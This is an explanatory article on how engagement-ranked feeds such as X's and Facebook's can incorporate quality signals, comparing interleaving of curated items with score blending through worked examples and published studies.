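# Adding a quality signal to a system that optimizes for engagement

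## How engagement ranking works and what a quality signal adds

Social media feeds, video sites and other recommender systems choose a few dozen items for each user from a stock far larger than anyone could look through. Most large platforms choose mainly by predicted engagement, an estimate of how likely the user is to click, like, comment on, share or keep watching each item. Engagement means any recorded user action on an item. Platforms can collect it easily and in huge quantities, and it is a reasonably good indicator of what people come back for. But it is ambiguous, because people also click on things they regret and reply to things that make them angry.

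A quality signal is a score or selection that expresses somebody's judgment of an item's worth and does not simply restate predicted engagement. Editors, paid raters, surveyed users or a trained classifier can supply it. Platforms rarely let such a signal determine the whole feed. They give it a limited share of the decision and let engagement determine the rest. That share may change nothing if the engagement objective, and the people who work to it, offset the signal's effect. The same problem may arise for chatbots whose developers train them partly on users' approval.

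### A feed request, step by step

X (2026) has published code and documentation for its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient example. When a user opens the app, the system looks up their recent actions and the accounts they follow. It then retrieves candidate posts. One component fetches recent posts from followed accounts, and another searches the rest of X for posts whose learned numerical representation is close to the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. The remaining posts go to the ranker, which scores them and puts them in order. Its main component is a neural network that estimates, for each post, the probability that the user will take each of a list of actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author and lingering on the post, but also muting, blocking and reporting.

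A weighted sum then turns these probabilities into one number:

score = w₁ · P(action₁) + w₂ · P(action₂) + … + wₙ · P(actionₙ)

Each P is the probability that this user will take that action on this post, and each w is a weight that the company sets. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reading of X's code done with AI help, puts the weights at 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. An invented post with a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply, 0.1% of a copied link and 0.01% of a report would score 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.0234, or about 0.097. If the chance of a report rose to 0.1%, the score would fall to −0.114. The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so the widely repeated claim that one report wipes out 468 likes is wrong. Rare actions need large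 weights to have a noticeable effect on the score.

After computing the sum, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author (the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*) and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It then picks the 50 highest-scoring posts, runs a final check for deleted posts, spam, violence and similar problems, and shows 35. It places ads and account suggestions around them.

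Meta describes much the same sequence for Facebook's Feed, with more than 100 prediction models. The formula in X's documentation contains only predicted user actions, and filters apply judgments about the content itself. Facebook's score also includes quality signals, which predict whether the user would call the post "worth your time" and whether the post is problematic and should rank lower.

Even a ranking formula made only of engagement terms reflects somebody's priorities. Twitter, as X was then called, released its formula in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes as a first for a major platform. According to the documentation quoted in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, a like weighed half as much as a retweet, and a reply that drew an answer from the tweet's author weighed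 as much as 75 retweets. No data set dictates that ratio, which came from someone's decision that the feed should produce conversation.

### Four levels at which a platform can optimize

"The platform optimizes for engagement" can mean several things, and arguments about quality signals go wrong when people mix them up. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, separate four levels:

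| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What the company or a team counts as success | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Long holdout | Whether 6 to 12 months of changes helped, against a random group of users who did not get them | Change in active users, impressions, quality |
| Launch test | Whether to ship one change, usually after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
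| Ranking formula | The order of posts for one user | Predicted click, predicted quality |

A quality signal can be present at one level and absent from another. A platform may include predicted quality in its ranking formula only because it expects more active users in the long run, so the company goal is still use of the product. Or the company may track views of rule-breaking content as a headline metric but leave them out of the formula because moderators handle the problem separately. The same change can also produce different results at different levels. When Facebook removed quality terms from some users' ranking, activity was up after a month but down after two years, so a launch test and a long holdout would have supported opposite decisions.

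The paper came out of an eight-hour off-the-record workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, including former staff of an eighth platform. They debated about 20 propositions, and the authors then added what public evidence they could find, much of it from internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. A journal version, *Ranking by Engagement and Non-Engagement Signals*, followed in 2025; Cunningham lists it as a New York Academy of Sciences publication. The paper is an unusually good source on industry practice, but it is largely insider testimony, and several authors worked for the platforms in question. Leaked experiments support some of the propositions, while others, such as the claim that ranking on survey answers helps retention, rest on what participants reported.

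Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms put substantial weight on quality metrics and accept some lost engagement in return, at least in the short run. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the study, went further in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, saying that nobody had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Ravi Iyer, another co-author, who used to work at Meta, added that the dominant terms were still engagement terms and always had been. Both can be true, since a realistic ranking formula is mostly engagement with some quality already mixed in. The open question is how much difference adding more would make.

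### Whose judgment a quality signal carries

Every quality signal depends on someone's judgment. The simplest case is editorial selection, where a trained person picks the items. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023), some of whose authors worked on Instagram's policies, compares this to an editor choosing stories and raises the concerns that it is hard to scale and that people disagree about who counts as an expert. For example, a feed that features public health authorities reflects the judgment of whoever chose them.

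Rater scores come from many paid people who judge quality by following written instructions. Google's search raters use a guide of about 200 pages. The people who wrote the guide made most of the judgments about quality that the raters apply.

A company can also collect labels from people, train a classifier on them, and use it to score millions of items that no one has reviewed. YouTube predicts which videos are "sensationalistic tabloid content", and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". These scores reflect the judgment of the labelers and of the staff who defined the label, plus the model's errors. Some scores use a rule of thumb instead of labelers. Facebook has used the traffic a website gets elsewhere as a rough check on the traffic it gets on Facebook, on the theory that a site popular only on Facebook is probably gaming the feed.

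Item-level surveys rely on users to judge posts. The platform asks a small random sample of viewers about a particular post, then trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys. The predictions are weak, though. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, which means they account for roughly 4% of the variation. They may still help when a ranker applies them across billions of choices, but they are not a reliable guide to what a given user would have said.

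Finally, a platform can look for approval across opposed groups, an approach often called bridging-based ranking. It uses ordinary likes or ratings but takes into account who gave them, so a post that both political camps approve of scores above one that a single camp loves. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with politically diverse engagement tended to be of much higher quality, with less bullying. Twitter's Community Notes selects fact-checking notes on a similar principle, and experiments have since tried the idea on whole feeds. The signal reflects the judgment of people who usually disagree, as well as the designer's assumption that their agreement indicates quality.

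### Is "worth your time" a value or another preference?

Facebook asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses predicted answers to rank posts for everyone. This survey prediction is harder to classify than the other signals because it may add a value to the system or only one more thing that users want.

A quality signal based on surveys arguably measures only a preference. Stray told Hendrix that predicting someone's survey answer uses the same technology as predicting their click. The answer concerns the respondent's own time, and no one has judged whether the post is good for anybody else. Some platforms also feed engagement data into their survey models, so a weak model could end up mostly reproducing the engagement score.

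Still, users' survey answers don't always match their clicks. A person can watch a video to the end and then report that it was a waste of ten minutes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on a spectrum from impulsive to deliberative, and its companion piece, *Long-Term User Value* (2025), argues that platforms should serve users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences. On this account, the survey answer is a preference, but one the user has had a moment to think about.

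Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, make the problem more exact by treating value as a hidden yes-or-no variable V. They try to estimate P(V = 1 | behaviors), the probability that a user values an item given everything the user did with it. Behavior alone cannot determine this probability because nobody observes V, so the designer chooses an anchor, an action A for which they can assume P(V = 1 | A = 1). On Twitter, the anchor was the "See less often" button. The researchers assumed that people who press it do not value the tweet, which sets the probability close to zero. With some further assumptions about how the behaviors depend on one another, they could then estimate from the data of millions of users how strongly each other action indicates value. Retweets were stronger evidence than replies, and replies were stronger evidence than clicks.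 The designer still makes a moral choice, since a different anchor would give "value" a different meaning, but makes it in one visible place.

A survey's results depend on how its question is worded. Participants at the workshop had often seen "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" produce quite different answers. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar and doesn't separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that former Facebook employees have claimed the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, much of the judgment behind the survey was the company's, even though users supplied the answers. *Retentive Relevance*, by contrast, presents a survey measure that its developers defend largely by how well it predicts whether users return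 the next day. A survey chosen for that reason alone is just a better way to predict engagement.

A predicted "worth your time" answer therefore qualifies as a quality signal if someone chose the question because a yes marks a better item and the prediction contains information that predicted engagement lacks. Even then, it predicts only whether users will consider their own time well spent, not whether the item is good for society. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking and also tested what would happen if the feed followed users' stated preferences instead. They found that divisive and emotionally charged posts became less prominent, but they warn that such a feed might reinforce bias toward the user's own group. People may sincerely judge it worth their time to hear from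 their own side.

### Where quality and engagement conflict

A quality signal can improve an engagement ranking only if the most engaging posts aren't already the best ones. Many of the workshop's participants reported a negative correlation between quality scores and predicted engagement that was large enough to be a serious ranking problem. They saw it most clearly for sharing, and for political and health content. In 2019 Facebook's analysts found that items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's internal scoring system. Another internal analysis found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent, got fewer "good for the world" answers than average and more "bad for the world" ones. Pinterest, as quoted by Social Media Today, also acknowledges that ranking purely on engagement can surface clickbait,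 or what its chief executive calls the "car crash we can't look away from".

Some of the evidence cited for the conflict between engagement and quality is less direct. On Twitter, each additional moral-emotional word is associated with a 12% higher chance of sharing, and one study of Facebook and Twitter found that posts about the opposing political side spread about twice as often as posts about one's own. Both findings are about language, and angry posts can be accurate and important, so the findings support the claim only to the extent that one counts angry language as a defect. The Twitter audit is more direct because Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked users themselves, who said that the hostile posts amplified by engagement ranking made them feel worse about the opposing political group.

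Switching off the ranker would not remove the conflict between engagement and quality. In *Divergent Patterns of Engagement with Partisan and Low-Quality News*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) studied seven platforms and found that higher-quality news drew less engagement, even after they accounted for differences between the people posting it and even where no algorithm ranked the feed. This suggests that the conflict comes from users' tastes.

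Quality and engagement also don't conflict everywhere. *The theoretical impact of AI-based quality evaluation of short-video health information* reports a correlation of 0.062, practically zero, between quality and likes in short videos about a lung cancer treatment. *The quality and reliability evaluation of Parkinson's disease-related short videos* found weak to moderate positive correlations overall, though few held up within a single platform. The evidence supports little more than the conclusion that the relationship is often negative and sometimes absent.

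In an invented example of the tradeoff, a system can show three of six posts. Each post has a predicted engagement score and a quality score between 0 and 1.

| Post | Engagement | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Ranking by engagement alone picks A, B and C, with total engagement of 2.40 and total quality of 1.10. Ranking by quality alone picks F, D and C, which raises total quality to 2.45 and cuts total engagement to 1.55. Any ranking that gives quality partial weight must produce totals between those of these two feeds.

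An analyst can easily miss the conflict between engagement and quality. Across the same six posts, the correlation between the two is about −0.80. Now suppose the platform already removes every post with quality below 0.35 and ranks the rest by engagement. A and B disappear, and users see C, D and E. Among those three the correlation is about +0.13, so anyone who analyzed only the posts users saw would conclude that quality and engagement don't conflict. A comparison with an unranked feed is misleading in the same direction. The three visible posts have an average quality of 0.63, against 0.56 for all six, so engagement ranking appears to have improved the feed when the filter caused all of the improvement.

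Cunningham and colleagues warn against both inferences, and the second remains an issue in published research. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. But the ranked feeds in both comparisons already included quality terms, so the chronological users lost at least some of that quality ranking along with the engagement predictions. The increases therefore don't show that ranking by engagement alone would reduce such content. To measure the underlying correlation, an analyst would have to score the whole pool of candidates before any filtering or ranking.

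## Interleaving: inserting curated items into the feed

Interleaving is the simplest way to give a quality signal a limited share of a feed. The platform keeps a separate pool of items that someone has judged worthwhile and inserts a few of them among the ranker's choices, at a set rate or in set positions. The ranker scores everything else as before. For example, a news app could reserve its second slot for an editor's pick, or a video site could show one public health video in every twenty.

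Engineers also use "interleaving" to mean a way of testing rankers. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) explains that a company merges the results of two rankers into one list, shows it to a user and credits each click to the ranker that supplied the result. In the "team draft" version, a randomly chosen ranker places its top item first, the other adds its best remaining item, and the ranker with more clicks wins. The method shows which ranker users prefer but doesn't measure how often they click on each one's results. According to *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020), its error becomes very high when the two click rates differ by 1% or less.

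An interleaving test gives both rankers roughly equal exposure and ends when the engineers know which performs better. Interleaving used to deliver content has no set end, and the curated pool usually gets a small share of the feed. Curated items keep their places even if they get fewer clicks, because they were inserted on somebody's judgment that clicks undervalue them.

### The procedure

A platform that wants to insert items has six decisions to make.

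1. Build the pool. At The New York Times, editors either pick eligible stories by hand or write the rules for a query that collects them, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). Outside ratings can do the same job. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, built a pool of 32,039 posts from 35 news accounts with high ratings for quality and low ratings for bias.

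2. Choose items for this user. The platform can show everyone the same items, draw them at random or pick the ones that suit the user best. In the "Add News" arm of their field experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, inserted topic-matched posts from 95 credible and ideologically diverse news sources.

3. Set the rate. This is the dose, for example two posts in every 40.

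4. Choose the positions. Inserted items can go in fixed places, in random places, or at the top for a while and then lower down.

5. Decide whether to add or replace. Li and colleagues removed as many posts as they inserted, at random, so the feed stayed the same length. Removing the lowest-ranked posts instead would normally sacrifice less engagement. Adding without removing looks free, but a user who stops after 30 posts will miss whatever the insertions pushed down to 31st place. It also dilutes the dose slightly, since four posts added to 40 make up 9% of the feed and not 10%.

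6. Cap repeats. A small pool soon runs out, and the same user starts to see the same items again. The Times moves a story down once a reader has opened it or has seen it a certain number of times. It counts several views close together as one, because otherwise the page changed so fast for frequent visitors that it felt like a slot machine.

In the earlier six-post example, ranking by engagement alone picked A, B and C. Suppose the platform reserves the third place for the post with the highest predicted engagement among those with a quality score of at least 0.85. Only D and F qualify, and D has the higher predicted engagement, so users see A, B and D. Total predicted engagement falls from 2.40 to 2.25, and total quality rises from 1.10 to 1.40.

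If the platform had filled the place with the highest-quality post, F, instead of letting the ranker choose from the pool, engagement would have dropped to 2.00, and F is only 0.05 higher in quality than D. Letting the ranker choose therefore often gives up little quality. However, A and B, the two worst posts of the six, still hold the top two places. Interleaving ensures that something good appears but doesn't change the rest of the feed, so it is a poor tool for a platform whose main problem is harmful posts.

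### Position and attention

Guaranteeing that 10% of items will come from the curated pool does not guarantee them 10% of users' attention. In a hypothetical feed of ten posts, everyone sees the first post, 85% of users reach the second, and 70, 58, 48, 40, 33, 27, 22 and 17% reach the third through tenth. The average user sees five posts. If one of the ten posts is curated, it gets 20% of all views in first place, 9.6% in fifth and 3.4% in tenth. Views may also overstate the attention it receives. If users spend half as long on the curated post as on the others, its share of viewing time in first place is about 11%.

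Li and colleagues tried to measure the effect of position with 13,835 simulated users run on the language model GPT-4o-mini. These agents saw feeds of 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost and follow over 20 rounds. Agents with an unmodified feed directed 1.1% of their actions at news. Inserting two news posts at random positions raised this to 7.6%, and inserting four raised it to 12.0%. Putting two posts in the first and third places raised it to 40.8%, a far larger gain than doubling the number of randomly placed posts.

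The size of that jump is somewhat suspect. Each agent received the whole feed as a single block of text, so it could not stop scrolling partway through. Its bias toward early posts must have come from how the model handles long lists, and people may behave quite differently. Li and colleagues compared their simulation with an experiment on people and found effects in the same direction and of similar size for a given dose, but the comparison covered only the number of inserted posts, not their position.

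Human readers do favor the top of a page, though less strongly. In *Nudging News Readers*, Mattis and colleagues (2024) asked 580 Dutch speakers to choose an article to read from a page with one article each on current affairs, sports, finance and entertainment. Each person did this four times. They were almost twice as likely to choose an article at the top as one lower down. The page had only four articles, so the difference is probably larger in a feed that users must scroll through.

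The same experiment tested labels on the current affairs article, such as "Most read" or a claim that it would make readers better-informed citizens. None of the three labels had a significant effect in the full sample, and only 13% of participants could identify the wording of all three afterward. A platform that wants people to read a curated item would do better to move it up the feed than to label it.

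### A week of environmental news

A British field experiment tested prominent placement under more natural conditions for seven days in the fall of 2023, and 502 people completed it. They read the news in an app built with Informfully, a platform that University of Zurich researchers had developed for such studies. The team added new articles from several major UK outlets every day, according to the data archive for *Nudges For News Recommenders* (Mattis, 2024).

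*Nudges for news recommenders* (2025) tested two ways of getting people to engage with environmental articles. One was to put the articles in prominent positions and highlight them visually. The other was to rewrite them automatically in simpler language, on the theory that difficulty puts readers off. The paper reports that prominent placement significantly increased how often people selected environmental news, how long they spent reading it and how much of it they could recall. Rewriting had no significant effect on any of the three. Neither change reduced users' satisfaction with the app.

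The recall result is the most useful of these because it indicates that people read some of the article. A rise in clicks alone could have come from people who opened the article and left at once, since a prominent item gets some accidental and half-interested clicks.

The experiment is a limited guide to social media feeds. The prominent articles were also highlighted, so the effect of position alone is unknown, and a platform that inserts a curated post without highlighting it might see a smaller effect. Participants had also agreed to use a news app for a study, whereas someone who opens a video app to relax can quickly swipe past an environmental story. The experiment lasted a week, which is too short to find out whether readers learn to ignore the favored slot.

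The experiment is a chapter of Mattis's doctoral thesis on such interventions, *Nudging News Engagement*. Mattis describes the effects across the thesis as relatively small. For example, people were 1.5 times as likely to click on a favored article, so if four readers in a hundred would have opened an article anyway, six would open it when it was favored. Mattis adds that such effects may compound over time, but a one-week experiment can't show whether they do.

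### Editors, heating and mainstream values

The New York Times has published an unusually detailed account of how its editors share control with an algorithm. The paper produces over 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 of them on its home page. By October 2024 algorithms helped to fill nearly half of that page. The usual one is a contextual bandit, a program that learns which stories appeal to which readers by trying them out and watching for clicks. Editors can override it in several ways, as Nieman Lab describes:

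| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Pinning | Keeps a story at the top for all readers until an editor removes it |
| Exposure boosting | Starts a story at the top, then moves it down at a rate the editors set until the algorithm takes over |
| Exposure minimum | Gives every story a minimum number of impressions before the algorithm takes over |

An impression is one showing of a story to one reader, whether or not the reader clicks. The Times introduced the exposure minimum because editors complained that less popular stories would vanish under a purely algorithmic system. Its staff acknowledge that higher minimums can reduce overall engagement, but they don't report by how much. They set the minimums through discussions with the newsroom and A/B tests. They report that engagement rose after algorithms took over the prominent features section in spring 2024, while editors' daily updates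 to it fell by a third. But the section had previously been programmed by hand, so the rise is little evidence of how much the minimums reduce engagement compared with an unrestricted algorithm.

TikTok's version was secret until January 2023, when Forbes reported that staff could "heat" a video by manually pushing it into users' For You feeds. An employee enters the number of views a video should get and the system delivers them, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. Heated videos accounted for around 1–2% of total daily views, according to an internal document obtained by Forbes and quoted by Deseret News. TikTok responded that only a few US-based people could approve videos for promotion in the US, and that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds, as eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform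 isnt as algorithmically driven* (2023) reports.

These two figures can both be true, because the internal document's figure is a share of views and the company's appears to be a share of videos. If they cover the same market and period, which is uncertain, the average heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. The company's figure makes the practice sound negligible because it leaves out how many times each video was watched.

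It is less clear that heating carries a quality signal at all. TikTok often used it to court influencers and brands, and a video boosted as part of a business deal hasn't been judged on its quality. The mechanism for inserting videos into the feed is the same whether or not they were chosen for quality.

China legally requires something like insertion. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require providers to "vigorously present" information that conforms to mainstream values where users are most likely to look. Article 11, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), lists front pages, main screens, hot search terms, selected topics, topic lists and pop-up windows. The article sets no rate, so a provider can't tell from the text how much approved material is enough.

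The best evidence on what such places contain predates the rule. Lu and Pan (2022), in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*, studied the trending page of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. They recorded its list of topics every hour from March to June 2020 and later collected 50,813 videos attached to those topics. Of the videos not about Covid-19, 42.5% came from accounts of the Communist Party, the government or official media. Ordinary users supplied 30.8%, celebrities 14.7% and unofficial media 12.0%.

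Only about a third of the official accounts' videos, or roughly one trending video in seven, were propaganda, even under a definition broad enough to include notices of road closures in Beijing. Much of the rest was human interest stories, breaking news and entertainment. Some topics trended because they were popular, while others appeared at the government's request or in collaboration with it, and the 42.5% includes both. The figure is evidence of a heavy official presence in a prominent place, but it can't measure what the 2022 rule changed.

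### A share that outsiders can count

The main argument for interleaving is that a platform can state in advance what share of the feed will be curated, and an outsider can check it afterward. If a company promises one public-interest post in every twenty, an auditor can verify this with only the pool of curated items and a log of what users saw. A weight in a ranking formula is harder to audit because its effect depends on every other score in the formula. Interleaving also keeps curated items in the feed when low predicted engagement would otherwise push them out.

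The promise has to specify its unit of measurement, as the dispute over heating shows. A share of items, a share of views and a share of viewing time can differ greatly, and a company that may choose among them afterward will choose the most flattering. In the original Forbes report, *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023), the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek said that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating would be a first step. Even insiders may need help to see what an algorithm selects. Editors at the Times couldn't tell whether their own stories were appearing in the algorithmic sections, because the system hid stories they had already read. Engineers had to build them a browser extension that displayed everything the algorithm had selected.

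A reserved place guarantees only that an item appears, and users can scroll past it. Prominent placement partly solves this, since readers in Mattis's experiments chose prominently placed articles more often and remembered them. But a better position displaces something more engaging, so the platform gives up more engagement for each extra reader. The ranker may also respond to each skipped insertion by showing less of the same kind elsewhere. The method is still viable, but the chance that users skip inserted items is a good reason to distrust any company that reports only how many it inserted.

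A harder problem is who chooses the pool. *TikTok Apparently Has A Secret 'Heating' Button To Make Any Video Viral* (Leow, 2023) reports that staff at TikTok and its parent company ByteDance used heating for personal interests as well as to promote creators. Somebody will steer readers regardless, because any news aggregator's placement and presentation affect what people read. *Nudges for news recommenders* starts from this premise, and it is a common reply to the problem of who chooses, but it gives no reason to hand the job to any particular editor.

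Interleaving at least confines the editor's power to the curated pool. A platform can publish the pool and the rules for entering it, or rely on outside ratings, as Li and colleagues did. If a badly chosen pool fills 5% of the places in the feed, it directly affects that 5%, whereas a bad quality score in the ranking formula can shift every post.

Interleaving works the same way whatever the curator's motives, which makes it more dangerous when governments are involved. Whoever controls the pool of curated items can fill a slot reserved for public health advice with propaganda. Safeguards such as a user opt-out and a ban on secret manipulation do little to prevent this when the authority that mandates the content also decides what counts as manipulation. China's rules contain both safeguards. Article 17 requires providers to let users switch off algorithmic recommendations or stop the tailoring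 to their personal characteristics, and Article 14 forbids providers to manipulate topic lists or control hot searches. Yet Article 11 requires providers to feature approved values in those same lists. A law requiring platforms to disclose their insertions would carry much less of this danger than one requiring them to insert particular content.

Even a state with that much power has to compete for attention once its videos are on the page. Lu and Pan found that official accounts on Douyin favored bright, very short videos, much like those of celebrities and ordinary users. SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up* summarizes later research by Lu, Pan and two colleagues, which found that local governments' videos focused more on everyday public virtue than on ideology or nationalism, and drew more likes, shares and comments than centrally produced ones.

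## Score blending: giving quality a weight in the ranking formula

In score blending, the platform gives each candidate post a quality score and combines it with predicted engagement before sorting the feed. This can change the position of every post. Interleaving doesn't change how the ranker orders its own posts, so the two worst posts in the six-post example, A and B, kept the top two places.

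### Adding and multiplying

The additive version is a weighted average:

s = (1 − w)e + wq

Here e is the post's predicted engagement, q is its quality score, and w is the weight on quality, from 0 to 1. The multiplicative version, or demotion, lowers the scores of posts that the platform considers poor:

s = e × m

The multiplier m is 1 for most posts and less than 1 for the rest.

With the additive formula, the six-post feed changes in jumps as the weight rises:

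| Weight on quality | Posts shown | Total engagement | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | A, B, C | 2.40 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 to 0.294 | A, C, B | 2.40 | 1.10 |
| 0.294 to 0.444 | A, C and D | 2.15 | 1.70 |
| Above 0.444 | C, D and F | 1.55 | 2.45 |

One post overtakes another when its weighted lead in quality exceeds its weighted deficit in engagement. D trails B by 0.25 in engagement and leads it by 0.60 in quality, so D moves ahead when 0.60w > 0.25(1 − w), which means a quality weight w above about 0.294. Below 0.25, the quality term doesn't change the ranking, and between 0.25 and 0.294 it only moves C above B. Above 0.444, users see the same three posts as they would if the platform ranked by quality alone, even though engagement still has more than half the weight until w reaches 0.5.

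Suppose the platform uses demotion instead and halves the score of any post with quality below 0.35. A falls to 0.45 and B to 0.40, so users see C, D and E, with total engagement of 1.75 and total quality of 1.90. E ranks above F, even though F's quality is far higher, because demotion lowers the scores of posts below the threshold but ignores quality differences among the rest. A milder multiplier of 0.8 would change only the order of A, B and C.

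The two formulas also respond differently to the size of the engagement score. An additive bonus doesn't depend on that score, so it can lift a good post that hardly anyone is likely to click. Multiplicative demotion takes more points from more engaging posts and can't raise any post's score. If engineers install a new model whose engagement scores are all twice as large, multiplicative demotion works exactly as before, but an additive bonus has half as much effect unless someone adjusts its weight.

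Multiplying a negative score by a fraction raises it. Halving a score of −0.114, for example, gives −0.057, which moves the post up. X multiplies scores after computing its weighted sum, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it first maps negative totals to a narrow range just above zero, so a multiplier meant to demote a post can't promote it.

Very large scores caused a worse failure at Facebook. The company could halve the score of a post its algorithms judged to be bad, which usually pushed the post far down the feed. But Nieman Lab (2021) reports from leaked documents that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Halving a post's score moves it below only the posts that score more than half as much, so the order doesn't change when the next post's score is a thousand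 times lower. Subtracting a penalty of ordinary size would have failed too. To make either formula reliable, engineers have to cap the engagement score or compress it, for instance by taking its logarithm and subtracting a large enough penalty from the result.

A platform can also apply a multiplier to one term of the formula instead of the total. X appears to do this with posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick reads the company's early December 2026 code release with help from the AI model Claude and finds that an automated check labels such posts. X says a post with the reply label earns no points for predicted replies, which amounts to m = 0 on that term alone. The public code omits the last switch, so the rule may not be active yet. If it is, the formula now includes a judgment about content, whereas before it contained only predicted user actions.

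### Nominal weight and real influence

The comparison between B and D depends only on the differences between their scores, so the effect of a weight depends on how widely each score varies. Suppose a classifier ranks the six posts in the same order of quality but scores them all between 0.5 and 0.6, using the formula 0.5 + 0.1q. D's quality lead over B shrinks from 0.60 to 0.06, and quality now needs a weight of 0.81 for D to overtake B. A company could truthfully say that quality has half the weight in its formula and still show the same feed as before.

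A better measure of influence is the weight multiplied by the score's standard deviation, which is the usual measure of spread:

relative influence of quality = wσ_q / ((1 − w)σ_e)

In the six-post feed, σ_e is about 0.20 and σ_q about 0.29. A weight of 0.3 therefore gives quality about 0.61 times as much influence as engagement, although the ratio of the weights is 0.43. With the cautious classifier, quality has only 0.06 times as much influence as engagement.

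One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between a model's predictions and users' survey answers. If such a model is well calibrated, its predictions have only a fifth of the spread of the answers. It separates good posts from bad ones poorly, so most of its predictions are near the average. The quality score's effective weight is then small unless engineers stretch the scores or raise w, and either step also amplifies the model's errors.

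The effect of a given weight also depends on the correlation between quality and predicted engagement. If the two rise together, even a large weight barely changes the order. If they conflict, the two terms cancel each other over much of the range, and a small increase in the weight can then change the feed substantially. That is why the choices among the six posts, which have a correlation of −0.80, switch from the engagement ranking's to the quality ranking's between weights of 0.29 and 0.45. At a correlation of exactly −1, the order would stay the same until quality had as much influence as engagement and then reverse completely, with no compromise ranking in between.

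Published weights can mislead even when they are accurate. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X released its working weights on August 13, 2026. Mick reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" response went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, while the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore grew by 29% in absolute terms but fell from about 86 to about 79 when measured in likes. The term's effect on the ranking also can't be determined from the weights alone, because it depends on how much the predicted chance of the response varies from post to post.

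### Survey predictions at Meta

Meta has published two accounts of how it blends survey predictions into video ranking. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict a favorable answer, and the ranking formula takes that prediction as an extra input. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest are ranked lower.

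The company had previously used rules of thumb to guess users' interests. When those rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, the user agreed 48.3% of the time. With the new model, this rose to 63.2%. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%.

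The model's main inputs are the ranker's own predictions about likes, watch time and other actions, which limits how much its score can add to predicted engagement. The question is also about the viewer's interests, not the video's worth. The small drop in rule violations is consistent with this, since a video can match someone's interests and still be false or cruel.

*Retentive Relevance* gives an explicit formula for a similar system. Its survey asks how likely users are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw. If p is the predicted probability of a favorable answer, the final score is:

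- the base score plus a fixed boost α, if p is above 0.76;
- the base score minus β(0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38;
- the base score unchanged, if p is between them.

The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the posts above it would get a favorable answer, and the lower one so that 60% of the posts below it would get an unfavorable one. The paper doesn't publish α and β. If they were 0.05 and 0.5, a post with p = 0.80 would gain 0.05, one with p = 0.70 would gain nothing, and one with p = 0.28 would lose 0.05. Leaving scores unchanged between the thresholds is a sensible way to use a weak signal, because it limits adjustments to posts where the model's prediction is fairly certain.

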